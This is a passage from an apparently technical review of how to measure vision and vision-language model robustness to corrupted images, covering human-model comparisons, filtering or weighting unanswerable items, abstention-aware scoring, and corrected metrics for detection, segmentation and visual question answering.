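The mix of corruptions matters at least as much. People did better than models on blur in both studies, but blur made up one of the 17 sets in 2021 and six of the 14 corruptions in the later study. Of the 12 sets on which models did better in 2021, only uniform noise reappears by name among the 14. The other 11 include rotated photographs, which Shen and colleagues couldn't have scored on their scale because Δv only suits corruptions that change pixel values without changing the geometry.

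Uniform noise therefore comes closest to a direct comparison, but the ranges of noise levels differ. The 2021 averages exclude the two strongest levels because people scored below 20% on them. Shen and colleagues kept the whole range, including the heavy noise where their models did best relative to people.

The models differ too. The later list omits the two most accurate models in 2021, Noisy Student and a large vision transformer that was trained on 14 million images and averaged 73.3%. It includes the third and fifth most accurate, CLIP (70.8%) and a ResNeXt-101 trained on 940 million images (69.8%). It also includes DINOv2 Giant, which led the ImageNet-C leaderboard at the time, so a weak selection of models does not obviously explain the gap.

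Shen and colleagues attribute the larger gap to their wider coverage of visual change. Their comparison with the 2021 study can't isolate that cause, because too much else differed between the studies. Crowdsourcing is an unlikely explanation, since it should lower human accuracy and make the gap look smaller. A clean test would use the same models and corruptions and vary only the range of visual change.

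Xu and colleagues came closer to this by dividing the 2021 human data by difficulty. Their scale doesn't depend on image quality at all. For each condition they calculated

score = (mean logit under distortion − mean logit without distortion) / standard deviation without distortion

where the logit of an accuracy a is ln(a / (1 − a)). A strongly negative score means that people found the condition hard. A clustering method then sorted the conditions into four groups, from nearly undamaged to extreme. Models usually beat people in the easiest group, but under strong blur people often beat the models. Whether models appear to be ahead overall therefore depends on how many conditions of each kind a study includes.

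Those results differ from the later ones for mildly damaged images. Under Gaussian noise, even the best three models of Shen and colleagues were less accurate than people until the images were very noisy. The reason is unclear, though the two studies used different photographs, participants and models.

Xu and colleagues leave out the extreme group, in which human accuracy was no better than guessing. This makes sense for their purpose of comparing the mistakes of people and models, but it would be a bad rule for estimating information loss, because it removes the conditions where a model's success could prove that information had survived.

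### Newer models

Every model that Shen and colleagues tested predates 2025, and nobody appears to have published HMRI or MRSI values for newer ones. The LAION-C study is the closest substitute. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models and two general-purpose models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. Nineteen people gave 11,400 answers in a laboratory, choosing among 16 categories. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the other studies.

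For each distortion and level, Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best model. The two were roughly level on mosaics, glitched images and vertical lines, though the best person beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on stickers, overlaid geometric shapes and a checkerboard of light and dark squares. People outperformed most models on mosaics and glitched images, so the similar scores there apply only to the leading models.

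Choosing the best observer separately for each condition probably overstates human accuracy, because each condition received only about 380 human answers on average, split among the participants, while each model answered 4,368 images.

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform people on unfamiliar distortions. Their test doesn't include ordinary blur, where earlier models trailed people most. They left out blur and similar corruptions because models trained on web images have already seen them. That is a good reason if the aim is to test models on unfamiliar distortions, but the study can't show whether newer models have caught up with people on blur.

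That could be checked without recruiting anyone, because Shen and colleagues published their human data and code. They report that generating 50,000 test images for a corruption took about an hour and a half, and that evaluating a model on them took 30 to 60 minutes.

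## Removing or down-weighting items that can no longer be answered

Researchers can remove corrupted images that nobody can read from the test, or give them less weight in the score. Comparing a model with the human accuracy curve, by contrast, keeps all of these images in the test. Mistakes in deciding which images are unreadable make the corrected score less accurate.

### Dropping whole conditions

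The quickest test is to look at a few examples. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark of methods for steering a vision model's internal representations, uses ImageNet-C but leaves out severity level 5 because the damage often hides the object. *Know What You do Not Know* left out two kinds of blur for similar reasons. But judging by eye can remove conditions that people handle well. When Hu and colleagues asked people only whether a picture showed a car, people tolerated more Gaussian noise than ImageNet-C contains, even at level 5.

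*AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), a benchmark that corrupts both the picture and the sound of video clips, reports a small human check. Participants watched 30 difficult clips at severity level 5 and chose one of 20 labels for each. They chose correctly about 89% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing, so most of these clips were still answerable. But 30 clips across 15 corruptions is only about two per corruption, too few to show that any particular corruption leaves clips answerable.

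The difficulty scale that Xu and colleagues built for 65 distortion conditions offers a more systematic way to choose. Its score, an effect size called Glass's Δ, is the change in the average logit of human accuracy, measured in standard deviations of the undistorted results. The average logit for undistorted images was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. If all participants had the same accuracy in a condition, the score would be:

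| Human accuracy | Logit | Difficulty score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | −2.7 |
| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 20% | −1.39 | −12.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a fall from 90% to 80% counts about twice as much as a fall from 55% to 45%. Dividing by the same standard deviation, the spread between people on clean images, gives all conditions a common unit. A more uniform group of participants would therefore produce larger scores for the same fall in accuracy. The score ranks conditions by difficulty but doesn't give the share of images that people could read.

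The clustering produced four groups, and the hardest consists of the 11 conditions in which people did no better than guessing. These are the lowest contrast, the strongest noise, the heaviest blur, the two strongest filters that remove coarse shading, and six conditions that jumble parts of the picture. One of the six narrowly missed the cutoff with a corrected p-value of 0.04, and would have counted as above guessing at the common 5% threshold.

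Dropping this group assumes that its average accuracy doesn't hide a few readable images. Agreement between participants is a sensitive way to check this. If everyone could read the same 3% of the images and guessed on the rest, average accuracy would be only 9%, but error consistency between two people would be 0.31 because both would get those same images right. Xu and colleagues found that agreement collapsed in the hardest group, so people could probably read almost none of its images.

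Xu and colleagues also describe these images as lacking enough information for recognition, but people's failure to recognize them in a 200-millisecond view cannot establish that.

The conditions that remain can also contain many unanswerable items. Xu and colleagues kept the images with 3% of their original contrast because people did significantly better than guessing on them. Geirhos and colleagues had dropped the same condition under their 20% rule, since people recognised fewer than about 15% of the images. Most images in this condition are unreadable to people but a few are not, so separating them requires judging each image individually instead of keeping or dropping the whole condition.

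### Human votes on each image

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023) collected such judgements for *VisAlign*, a dataset for comparing human and machine perception. The task is to name one of ten mammals, such as a tiger, zebra or elephant, or to abstain. Lee and colleagues chose mammals because biology defines the classes clearly and most people know them. The test set has 900 images in three groups:

- 300 must-classify images clearly show one of the ten mammals, sometimes in an unlikely setting or with slight noise designed to fool a model.
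- 400 must-abstain images show something else, such as a truck, a donkey, a drawing of an elephant, or a creature with an elephant's head and a zebra's body.
- 200 uncertain images show one of the ten mammals, but with part of the picture cropped away or with one of 15 corruptions at an intensity from 1 to 10.

The uncertain images have no single correct response, so Lee and colleagues recorded how 134 people responded to each one on Amazon Mechanical Turk. People could name one of ten mammals or choose an option for images that were unrecognisable or showed none of them. The task also included corrupted pictures of other things, and the researchers discarded the results of anyone who labelled one of these as a mammal. This removes people who guess, but the remaining panel is unusually cautious and may abstain on images that others would get right.

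Lee and colleagues say that 134 responses estimate the true distribution to within 5%. For an image that splits people evenly, the usual 95% margin of error with 134 responses is about 8.5 points either way, so their figure must use a different definition of error or a lower confidence level. The margin shrinks to about 5 points when 90% of people agree.

Their main score compares a model's probabilities with the human responses, using the Hellinger distance:

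H = √( ½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

Here pᵢ is the share of people who gave response i, and qᵢ is the probability the model gave it, with abstention as an eleventh response. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

Suppose 60% of people see a tiger in a dark picture and 40% abstain. A model that puts 60% on "tiger" and 40% on abstaining has a distance of 0 from the human responses. If it puts the 40% on "zebra" instead, the distance is 0.63. A model that correctly puts 100% on "tiger" has a distance of 0.47, so it scores worse than the first model even though it extracted more information from the picture.

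That penalty suits the aim of Lee and colleagues, who want models to be uncertain where people are. But it makes the distance a poor measure of model fragility, because a model can be penalized for recognizing images better than people do. The distance also depends heavily on training. A vision transformer trained only on pictures of the ten mammals had an average distance of 0.67 on the uncertain images, compared with 0.26 when it was first trained on ImageNet. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the human votes are likely to stay useful for longer than the results.

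### A weighted score

Votes like these can decide how much each corrupted image counts. Let wᵢ be the estimated probability that item i is still answerable, and let kᵢ be 1 if the model answers the corrupted version correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted accuracy is

A = Σ wᵢkᵢ / Σ wᵢ

To measure how much of its performance a model keeps, divide this by the clean accuracy with the same weights. If cᵢ is 1 when the model gets the clean version right, then

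weighted retention = Σ wᵢkᵢ / Σ wᵢcᵢ

If every weight is 0 or 1, this becomes retention on answerable items, which is the corrupted score divided by the clean score, both computed on only those items.

The simplest weight is the share of people who name the object correctly, corrected for guessing if they had to choose an answer. But this share is not the probability that the image contains the answer. Suppose 40 of 134 people identify a tiger, nearly everyone else abstains, and hardly anyone names another animal. The image almost certainly contains evidence of a tiger, but a weight of 0.3 would treat it as probably unanswerable. The share is a reasonable weight if the benchmark is meant to measure what typical people can see, but this image should have a weight near 1 if the benchmark is meant to measure what the pixels contain.

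Weighting can also make a model look more fragile than it is. Suppose a test can't distinguish five readable images from five unreadable ones, so all ten get a weight of 0.5. A model that gets only the five readable ones right has a weighted accuracy of 50%, even though it made no avoidable mistakes. The problem shrinks as better evidence moves the weights towards 0 and 1.

### Splitting the fall in two

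An example with weights of 0 and 1 shows how much the correction can matter. A model's accuracy falls from 0.80 on clean images to 0.485 on corrupted ones, and a human test shows that 70% of the items are still answerable.

| Items | Share of test | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Contribution to the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable | 70% | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.133 |
| Unanswerable | 30% | 0.707 | 0.10 | 0.182 |
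| All | 100% | 0.80 | 0.485 | 0.315 |

Each group's contribution to the overall fall in accuracy is the fall within that group multiplied by the group's share of the test. Accuracy on the answerable items falls by 0.19, and they make up 0.7 of the test, so they contribute 0.133. The remaining 58% of the overall fall comes from items that people could no longer answer. The ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy is 0.61 on the full test, but on the answerable items it is 0.65/0.84, or 0.77.

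An easy mistake in the last division is to filter only the corrupted images and keep the old clean score, which gives 0.65/0.80, or 0.81. This is too high because the answerable items were easier even before corruption, so the ratio compares easy corrupted images with a mixture of easy and hard clean ones. The mistaken ratio can even exceed 1. If accuracy on the answerable items fell from 0.84 to 0.82, it would be 0.82/0.80, or 1.03, and the model would seem to have improved under corruption.

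The 0.133 from answerable items is close to model fragility, and the 0.182 from unanswerable items is close to information loss, but neither match is exact. If the test has ten equally common classes, an accuracy of 0.10 on the unanswerable items is what guessing would give, so the whole 0.182 is unavoidable as long as the filter is right. With four equally common classes, guessing would give 0.25, so the model could have avoided 0.045 of the 0.182 by guessing at random instead of following whatever misled it. Even the best observer might miss a few answerable items that most people get right, so the 0.133 may include a little information loss.

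### How filtering goes wrong

With few raters, chance strongly affects which items survive. Suppose 60% of all people can identify a certain image, and the rule is to keep an image if most raters get it right. A panel of five will wrongly reject this image 32% of the time, while a panel of 134 will do so only about 1% of the time. But asking 134 people about each of ImageNet-C's 3.75 million images would take about 500 million responses. Specialist tasks also have few qualified raters. Lee and colleagues estimate that a chest X-ray task with 14 diseases would need at least 107 radiologists to meet their 5% error bound.

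Lucky guesses keep unreadable items in the test. If raters guess at random between two options, a majority of a five-person panel will be right on half of the unreadable images. With four options, the figure is 10%. Letting raters abstain reduces this problem, but the results then depend on how willing raters are to answer when unsure.

Using the same responses to select the images and to measure the human ceiling also inflates the ceiling. In the two-option case, the raters would score 69% on the unreadable images that pass the filter, because the filter keeps the images on which they had lucky guesses. A second group of raters would score 50% on the same images, which would reveal the error.

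The threshold for keeping an item can change the result as much as the model does. Suppose 90% of people can read the corrupted images in one third of a test set, 60% can read those in another third and 30% can read those in the last. A model gets 85% right on the clean versions of all three groups, and 80%, 60% and 30% right on the corrupted versions. Its retention is 0.94 at a threshold of 80% of people, 0.82 at 50% and 0.67 at 20%. A researcher who chooses the threshold after seeing the results can make the model look robust or fragile, and in some cases can choose which of two models ranks first. Fixing the threshold in advance prevents this, and reporting the score at several thresholds shows readers how much depends on it. Hao and Floresca do something similar when they recalculate, under alternative definitions, the severity at which they say a medical model stops being reliable.

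Human filters also remove items that machines can still solve. Suppose a second model has the same accuracy as the first on the answerable items in the example above, but gets 40% of the unanswerable ones right in a ten-class test. Retention on answerable items is 0.77 for both, so the filtered score doesn't show the second model's advantage. That advantage also proves that some of the discarded images still contained evidence. At least 0.09 of the first model's 0.182 fall on those images was therefore avoidable, which raises the avoidable part of its whole fall from 0.133 to at least 0.223.

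Reporting accuracy on the discarded items can reveal whether some are still answerable. If the items are unanswerable, no model should do reliably better on them than it could by guessing. If a model does, researchers should return the items it can solve to the test, preferably after confirming the result with other models, since a single correct answer may be luck.

### Selecting items by how models behave

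Human votes are expensive, so some benchmarks use models to choose the items instead. The clearest example is BENCH-C, the set of 849 questions mentioned earlier, which Sui, Li and colleagues introduced in *Benchmarking Corruption Robustness of LVLMs* (2025, revised 2026).

They started with 4,000 multiple-choice questions from six existing benchmarks. For each of the three small models that did the selecting, and for each corruption, they measured how much the answers varied across the five severity levels:

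variation = (1 − Σ πₖ²) / (1 − 1/K)

where πₖ is the share of the five answers that went to option k, and K is the number of options. Five identical answers give 0. With four options, the answers A, A, A, C, B give 0.75. They averaged this value over the corruptions and models, and discarded questions with an average of zero. They then ranked the rest by a combination of variation and how different each question was from those already chosen, and kept the ones that scored above the mean.

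This formula doesn't use the reference answer. Suppose a sign is readable at the first three severity levels and unreadable at the last two, where the model guesses. The model might answer A, A, A, C, B. A model that handles strong blur badly might give the same answers about a sign that stays readable at every level. Both questions get a variation of 0.75, although the first reflects information loss and the second reflects model fragility.

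Picking at random among four options at each of the five levels gives an even higher average variation, 0.80. The selection may therefore favour questions whose evidence disappears early. This isn't certain, because a model that has no usable evidence often falls back on the same option every time. The variation is then 0, and the question is likely to drop out.

The kinds of question in BENCH-C add to the suspicion. Its largest categories include web pages, maps and charts, and Sui and colleagues explain that such questions depend on fine detail, layout and text. Blur and pixelation destroy these first.

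Neither version of the paper reports checking whether the questions can still be answered from the corrupted images. The revised version verifies that the selected questions still come from all six sources and cover many topics. It also shows that answers to these questions vary for 13 other models, not just the three used to select them. That is good evidence that the questions are sensitive to corruption in general, but the same pattern would appear if corruption had removed the information needed to answer them. Nobody seems to have asked people to answer the questions from the corrupted images.

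Sui and colleagues call BENCH-C a testbed of questions that respond to corruption, and don't claim that it represents failures in ordinary use. They say its results describe types of failure, not how common they are. Within those limits, it is useful for comparing how models' confidence changes. But its average fall in accuracy, about 7 points, can't show how fragile the models are, because we don't know what share of the items can still be answered.

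Sui and colleagues followed each model's answers to each question as a corruption got stronger, which gave 209,703 sequences. In some sequences, a model is right on the clean image, wrong at one severity level and right again at a higher one. The evidence was probably still in the image when the model failed, unless the later success was a lucky guess or the higher level was milder for that image. These temporary failures therefore suggest fragility. Sequences in which the model becomes wrong and stays wrong are ambiguous, so human checks would be most valuable there.

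A model's dependence on the image also appears to be a weak signal of answerability. *Visual Dependence Does Not Imply Answerability* (2026) tests the idea that a question is answerable if removing the relevant part of the image changes the model's response. In experiments with InstructBLIP, an older vision-language model, such changes barely distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The benchmark includes mismatched questions and images as well as ordinary ones, so the result may not carry over exactly to blur and noise, but it does suggest caution about replacing human judgements with a model's responses.

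### Giving credit for abstaining

An unanswerable item can stay in the test if the scoring accepts "I can't tell" as the right response. Lee and colleagues do this with a second measure, which they call a reliability score. An uncertain image counts as must-classify if more than half of people name the animal correctly, and as must-abstain otherwise. A model then earns the following points:

| Type of image | Right animal | Abstains | Wrong animal |
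|---|---|---|---|
| Must-classify | 1 | 0 | −c |
| Must-abstain | 0 (uncertain images only) | 1 | −c |

The penalty c depends on how serious a wrong answer is. A model that correctly identifies an animal most people can't see scores 0, which avoids the penalty but is less than it would have scored by abstaining. The cutoff at one half is also abrupt. If 68 of 134 people recognise a zebra, the right answer scores 1 and abstaining scores 0. If 67 recognise it, the right answer scores 0 and abstaining scores 1.

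Lee and colleagues set the penalty c to 0, 450 and 900 and found that nearly all the scores were negative at the two higher values, where a few mistakes outweigh hundreds of good decisions. A moderate penalty is more informative. Their figures imply that a Swin Transformer earned 737 points before penalties and made 100 wrong predictions, while a vision transformer with a more cautious abstention rule earned 639 points and made 66. The cautious model has the higher total when the penalty exceeds about three points per wrong prediction.

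A benchmark that gives credit for abstaining also needs to test whether the model answers when it can, because a model could otherwise score well by refusing everything. Hao and Floresca gave medical vision-language models an "I don't know" option, and one model, Ovis, chose it for all 2,930 undamaged eye photographs. If they had tested Ovis only on unreadable versions of those photographs, its refusals might have looked like good judgement.

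Dual accuracy, a measure used in *Dr. No* (2026), pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version. The model gets credit only if it answers the first correctly and abstains on the second, so a model that always answers and one that always abstains both score zero. In the benchmark behind this measure, the unsolvable versions have a missing answer, unsuitable options or a question that doesn't fit the image. A clean photograph and a copy too corrupted to answer from would make a similar pair.

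For corruption, though, a pair isn't quite enough, because a model could get full marks by answering whenever the image looks clean and abstaining whenever it looks damaged. The test also needs a corrupted version that people can still read, and the model should answer on that one too. This third image would detect a model that abstains on a slightly noisy picture of an obvious car.

The wording of the task can also change the result. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) distinguishes between asking a model directly whether a question is answerable and giving it only the image and the question to see whether it abstains on its own. It also reports performance on answerable and unanswerable questions separately, which makes excessive caution visible even when the average is good. A safety test should include the setting where the model gets only the image and the question, since users will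 usually just ask their question.

Hao and Floresca also put every degraded image to the model twice, once with the "I don't know" option and once without it. If a model abstains when it can, but its forced answers to the same images are right much more often than anyone could manage without seeing them, the images still contained evidence the model could use. An abstention therefore doesn't prove that an item is unanswerable, even when the model is usually reliable.

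## Corrected scores for detection, segmentation and visual question answering

In image classification, dropping an unanswerable item means dropping one image. Dropping whole images is too crude for detection and segmentation, because one image can contain both readable and unreadable parts. Visual question answering has a further complication, since a model can get some questions right without the image.

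### Detection: ignoring objects that have vanished

A street photograph in heavy fog may still show a bus in the foreground when the pedestrians behind it are no longer visible. The bus can still be used to test a detector, so the correction has to exclude individual objects rather than the whole photograph. Detection benchmarks already use ignore marks for this. A detector isn't penalized for missing a marked object, and any box it draws around one counts neither for nor against it.

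Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 objects in clean images and 48 in the corrupted copies. Its recall, the share of objects it finds, falls from 0.80 to 0.48, a ratio of 0.60. People then judge that 30 of the objects have vanished from the corrupted copies, so the scoring ignores those 30 in both versions. Of the other 70, the detector finds 56 in the clean images and 45 in the corrupted ones, which raises the ratio to 0.80. Of the 32 lost detections, 11 involved objects that people could still see.

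The detector also found three of the 30 vanished objects, either by using traces that people missed or by putting boxes where cars usually stand. Such hits are worth reporting separately, as is accuracy on discarded images.

Benchmarks rarely report recall alone, because a detector could find every object by drawing boxes everywhere. Average precision also accounts for false alarms. The scoring program goes through the boxes from most to least confident, and at each correct box it calculates the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are correct. A simple version of average precision is the sum of these values divided by the number of objects. An object the detector misses adds nothing to the sum but still counts in the divisor. If 30 of 100 objects have vanished, a detector that finds all the others with no false alarms scores only 0.70. Ignore marks remove this cap by taking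 the vanished objects out of the divisor.

Deleting the vanished objects from the answer key would also remove the cap but would create a new error. Suppose two of the five cars in a scene have vanished in the fog, and a detector returns three boxes, all correct. The most confident box is on a visible car, the second on a vanished one and the third on another visible one.

| Treatment of the vanished cars | How the three boxes count | Average precision |
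|---|---|---|
| Kept as ordinary objects | hit, hit, hit | (1 + 1 + 1)/5 = 0.60 |
| Deleted from the answer key | hit, false alarm, hit | (1 + 2/3)/3 = 0.56 |
| Given ignore marks | hit, not counted, hit | (1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 |

Deletion gives the lowest score of the three because it turns a correct box into a false alarm. With ignore marks, boxes on empty background still count as false alarms, so a detector that reports cars all over a blank grey image loses points, as it should.

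An object that is invisible at severity level 5 may be easy to see at level 2, so each condition needs its own marks, and the clean score has to be recalculated with each set. A corrected rPC would divide the average of the corrupted scores by the average of the matching clean scores.

Ignore marks record only whether an object is still visible, but a detector also has to place its box accurately. COCO averages the score over ten overlap requirements, from 50% to 95%. Heavy blur can smear a car's edges over many pixels while leaving the car easy to recognise, and then nobody could place a box with 95% overlap except by luck. Such a car would need an ignore mark at the strict requirements but not at the lenient ones. Elastic transform shifts the objects themselves, and the remedy is to move the reference boxes too.

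Pascal VOC already has ignore marks for objects judged difficult, and COCO has them for crowds too dense to box one by one. But annotators made these marks on clean photographs, so the marks don't show what a corruption has erased. Recent work still scores corrupted images against all the original labels. For example, *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tests four families of detectors this way on COCO images corrupted at five severity levels. Its main contribution is a warning signal that measures how far an image's features lie from those of clean images. This signal could help a system notice bad conditions, but it can't supply ignore marks because it gives one number per image, which doesn't distinguish the bus from the pedestrians. Its threshold also comes from clean images, so a picture can trigger the warning while every object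 in it is still visible.

The missing labels are human judgements of whether each object is still visible in each condition. COCO's usual validation set has about 36,000 objects in 5,000 images, so 75 conditions would require 2.7 million judgements with one rater per object. A random sample of 150 images would require about 81,000. That could be enough to estimate how much of the fall in score comes from objects that are no longer visible. A similar sample from Cityscapes would help explain why Faster R-CNN's rPC was 33% there and 50% on COCO. Raters should search the image without seeing the reference boxes, because a box drawn on a grey patch would reveal that an object is there.

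### Segmentation: void pixels and credit for abstaining

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road or car, to every pixel. The usual score is intersection over union (IoU). For the class "road", IoU is the number of pixels labeled road by both the model and the reference, divided by the number labeled road by at least one of them. Benchmarks average IoU over the classes.

Annotators often leave pixels unlabelled when they can't tell what is there, and the scoring program skips these void pixels. They work much like ignore marks and are a reasonable way to keep information loss out of the score, but they also hide dangerous errors. If a pedestrian is standing in a dark patch marked void, a model can label the patch as open road with high confidence and its score won't drop.

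Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2019), in *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, proposed a score that keeps many of these pixels in the test and lets the model declare them invalid, meaning unreadable. For each class, the uncertainty-aware IoU is

UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

For the class "road", the five terms count these pixels:

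- TP (true positives): road pixels that the model labels as road
- FP (false positives): other pixels that the model labels as road
- FN (false negatives): road pixels that the model labels as something else
- TI (true invalids): road pixels that the model declares invalid and that people couldn't read either
- FI (false invalids): road pixels that the model declares invalid although people could read them

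If the model never declares a pixel invalid, UIoU is the same as IoU.

Suppose a scene has 100 road pixels, of which people can read 70, and neither of two models labels anything else as road. The first model assigns a class to every pixel and gets 63 of the readable pixels and 12 of the unreadable ones right, so its UIoU is 75/100, or 0.75. The second marks all 30 unreadable pixels and 5 readable ones as invalid, then labels 60 of the rest correctly and 5 wrongly. Its UIoU is (60 + 30)/100, or 0.90. If the 30 unreadable pixels were excluded as void, the first model would score 63/70, or 0.90, and the second 60/70, or 0.86.

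UIoU gives the same credit for the right class on an unreadable pixel as for abstaining, so a model that can recognise pixels people can't isn't penalised for labelling them. This is fairer than the reliability score of Lee and colleagues, which gives a correct answer on an unreadable item less credit than an abstention. However, a model that declared every pixel in the example invalid would still score 0.30, because UIoU measures the ability to identify unreadable pixels as well as the ability to classify readable ones. IoU on the readable pixels is a better measure of model fragility alone.

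To calculate UIoU, researchers need the true class of unreadable pixels. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool photographed the same streets in Zurich by night and by day to get these labels. An annotator first labelled only the regions she was certain about from the night photograph. She then used the matching daytime photograph to label more of the scene, without changing her first labels, and left anything still unclear as void. In the resulting dataset, Dark Zurich, 57 million of the 272 million labelled pixels (21%) were unreadable at night. When different annotators repeated the work on 20 images, they agreed on whether a pixel was readable for 95% of pixels. The first version had 151 annotated night images, and *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2020) describes a version with 201.

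*ACDC* (Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, 2021) extended the method to 4,006 driving images, divided about equally among fog, night, rain and snow. Annotators could also consult the original video when completing the labels. The paper also replaced the single UIoU value with average UIoU (AUIoU). A model gives each pixel a confidence from 0 to 1, and the scoring program treats pixels below a threshold as if the model had declared them invalid. The program calculates UIoU at many thresholds and averages the results.

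The results for DeepLabv3+, a network that is now dated, show how much unreadable pixels contributed to its errors:

| Source of the confidence values | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 68.7 | 59.2 | 73.5 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| The network's own confidence | 66.4 | 59.1 | 70.6 | 67.9 | 67.8 |
| The annotators' masks | 73.1 | 67.1 | 75.0 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

If confidence is always 100%, the score equals the ordinary IoU. In the last row, the network abstains on exactly the pixels that people couldn't read, so all of those count as correct. This raises the score by only 3.3 points overall and by 7.9 at night. The other 26.7 points that separate the network from a perfect score come from pixels that people could read. Unreadable pixels were a small part of the problem, and the masks probably overstate their number, since annotators left a pixel unlabelled whenever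 they had any doubt. Fragility accounts for only part of the 26.7 points, since HRNet, the best network in the study, scores 80.4 even on the ordinary daytime scenes of Cityscapes.

Using the network's own confidence lowered the score slightly. Sakaridis and colleagues conclude that such confidence values are a poor guide to what is readable. Averaging over thresholds may also have lowered the score, since it includes strict ones at which a network abstains on many pixels that it labels correctly. On Dark Zurich, Sakaridis and colleagues looked at each threshold separately, and the best one raised the score of all three models by about 3 points. That figure somewhat overstates the gain because the best threshold was chosen on the test images.

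Dark Zurich and ACDC have the labels that a corrected segmentation score needs, but only for real darkness and weather. Their clear-weather photographs come from separate drives, so cars and pedestrians have moved, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison with the clean scene works only for things like buildings and road. In synthetic corruptions of Cityscapes, the clean photograph matches the corrupted one and already has labels, but there are no masks of what people can still recognize. Full masks would be slow to make, since each ACDC image took 3.3 hours to annotate. It would be faster to mark random points in the corrupted images and ask people what is there.

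### Visual question answering: the no-image floor

Visual question answering needs labels for each pair of image and question, because answerability depends on both. Some pairs are unanswerable even before the image is corrupted. *Know What You do Not Know* gives the example of asking how many bamboo trees are in a photograph, which even a person should not be able to answer. Such pairs should be excluded from both the clean and the corrupted test.

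A model can also guess an answer from the wording of the question. For example, "yellow" is a good guess for the colour of a banana, however bad the picture is. To measure this effect, Saxena and colleagues also ran both question sets in VLM-RobustBench with the images removed. A model's visual gain is the number of points it gains from having the clean images, and its relative corruption error (RCE) is the share of that gain lost to corruption. These are the results for the nine models in their main comparison, with average accuracies calculated from the figures for each model.

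| | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 869 | 532 |
| Average clean accuracy | 88.2% | 36.0% |
| Average accuracy without images | 41.5% | 24.0% |
| Average visual gain | 46.7 points | 11.9 points |
| Mean RCE, from lowest to highest model | 3.5% to 7.7% | −6.8% to 24.2% |
| Highest RCE for a single setting, averaged over models | 65.6% (strong upsampling) | 77.6% (strong zoom blur) |

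MMMU-Pro questions have ten options, so random guessing would get 10% right. The models got 24% right without the images, so 10% is much too low a floor.

The extreme RCE values on MMMU-Pro reflect small changes in accuracy. Gemma-3-12B has the highest mean RCE, at 24.2%, but its visual gain is only 10.8 points, so the average loss is 2.6 points. Qwen3-VL-4B has a negative value because corruption raised its average accuracy by half a point, or about three questions. MMBench is more informative because the images matter more there. The nine models lost between 26 and 34 points on it under strong upsampling, a resizing operation.

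The no-image accuracy can serve as the floor of a corrected score:

retention above the floor = (corrupted accuracy − no-image accuracy) / (clean accuracy − no-image accuracy)

with all three accuracies computed on the answerable items only. On the full test, this is the same as one minus the RCE.

Suppose a model gets 88% right on clean images, 70% on corrupted ones and 40% without images. The plain ratio is 70/88, or 0.80. Subtracting the 40% floor from both scores gives 30/48, or 0.63, so the model has lost a larger share of its gain from the images than the plain ratio indicates. Suppose also that people find 20% of the corrupted items unanswerable, and the model scores 40% on those, as it does without images. Its accuracy on the remaining items must then be 77.5%. If its clean and no-image accuracies on them are still 88% and 40%, retention above the floor is 37.5/48, or 0.78. With these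 numbers the two corrections nearly cancel. If every corrupted item were still answerable, the result would stay at 0.63.

The corrected score also depends on which no-image accuracy is used as the floor. Without images, Molmo2-4B answered 44.9% of the MMBench questions correctly and InternVL3.5-8B answered 38.3%. Strong upsampling lowered InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy by 31.7 points, which is 62% of its visual gain measured from its own floor. Measured from Molmo2-4B's higher floor, the same drop would be 72% of the gain. A model's own floor is the right one for measuring how much of its benefit from images survives. The highest no-image accuracy of any model is better for estimating information loss, because the best possible observer would exploit the wording of the questions at least that well.

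Many studies still use the plain ratio. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports it for eight vision-language models on eight question sets. The paper also reports how often a model stays correct on the questions it got right with the clean image. This second measure excludes questions the model got wrong even with the clean image, but not questions whose evidence the corruption destroyed. Two of the sets, TextVQA and InfoVQA, depend on reading text in the image, so strong blur could easily destroy the evidence.

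The main test avoids this problem by adding distracting details to clear images. Human experts examined every edited image and kept 506 in which the added detail was irrelevant and the answer unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy still fell from 81.6% to 78.1%. Information loss can't explain that fall, because the evidence was still visible.

Two 2026 benchmarks of corrupted images come close to having the labels this correction needs. For *MedQ-Deg*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) had three radiologists review each pairing of a degraded medical image with a question. They discarded a pair if the damage had destroyed the features needed to answer, or if the wording alone made the answer obvious. This removed about 8.3% of the pairs and left 24,894. Radiologists had also set the severity levels so that diagnosis was still feasible at the strongest one, which may be why so few pairs failed. The accuracy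 losses reported for 40 models on *MedQ-Deg* are therefore better evidence of fragility than those from most benchmarks. However, a feature can survive in part and still be too faint to support the answer, and people may overlook clues in the wording that models exploit. Running the models without images would test for such clues.

Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, built a test from 273 questions that come with text, sound, and images or video. Annotators checked 19,944 corrupted versions of the sound and images and kept the 80.5% that people could still interpret. On the retained versions, strong visual noise lowered the accuracy of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84.2% to 73.6%. But an image that people can interpret may no longer show the detail needed to answer the question. Kang and colleagues treat whether the answer survives as a separate check. They also compare each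 corrupted score with the clean score on all 273 questions, which could distort the fall slightly if filtering removed every version of some questions.

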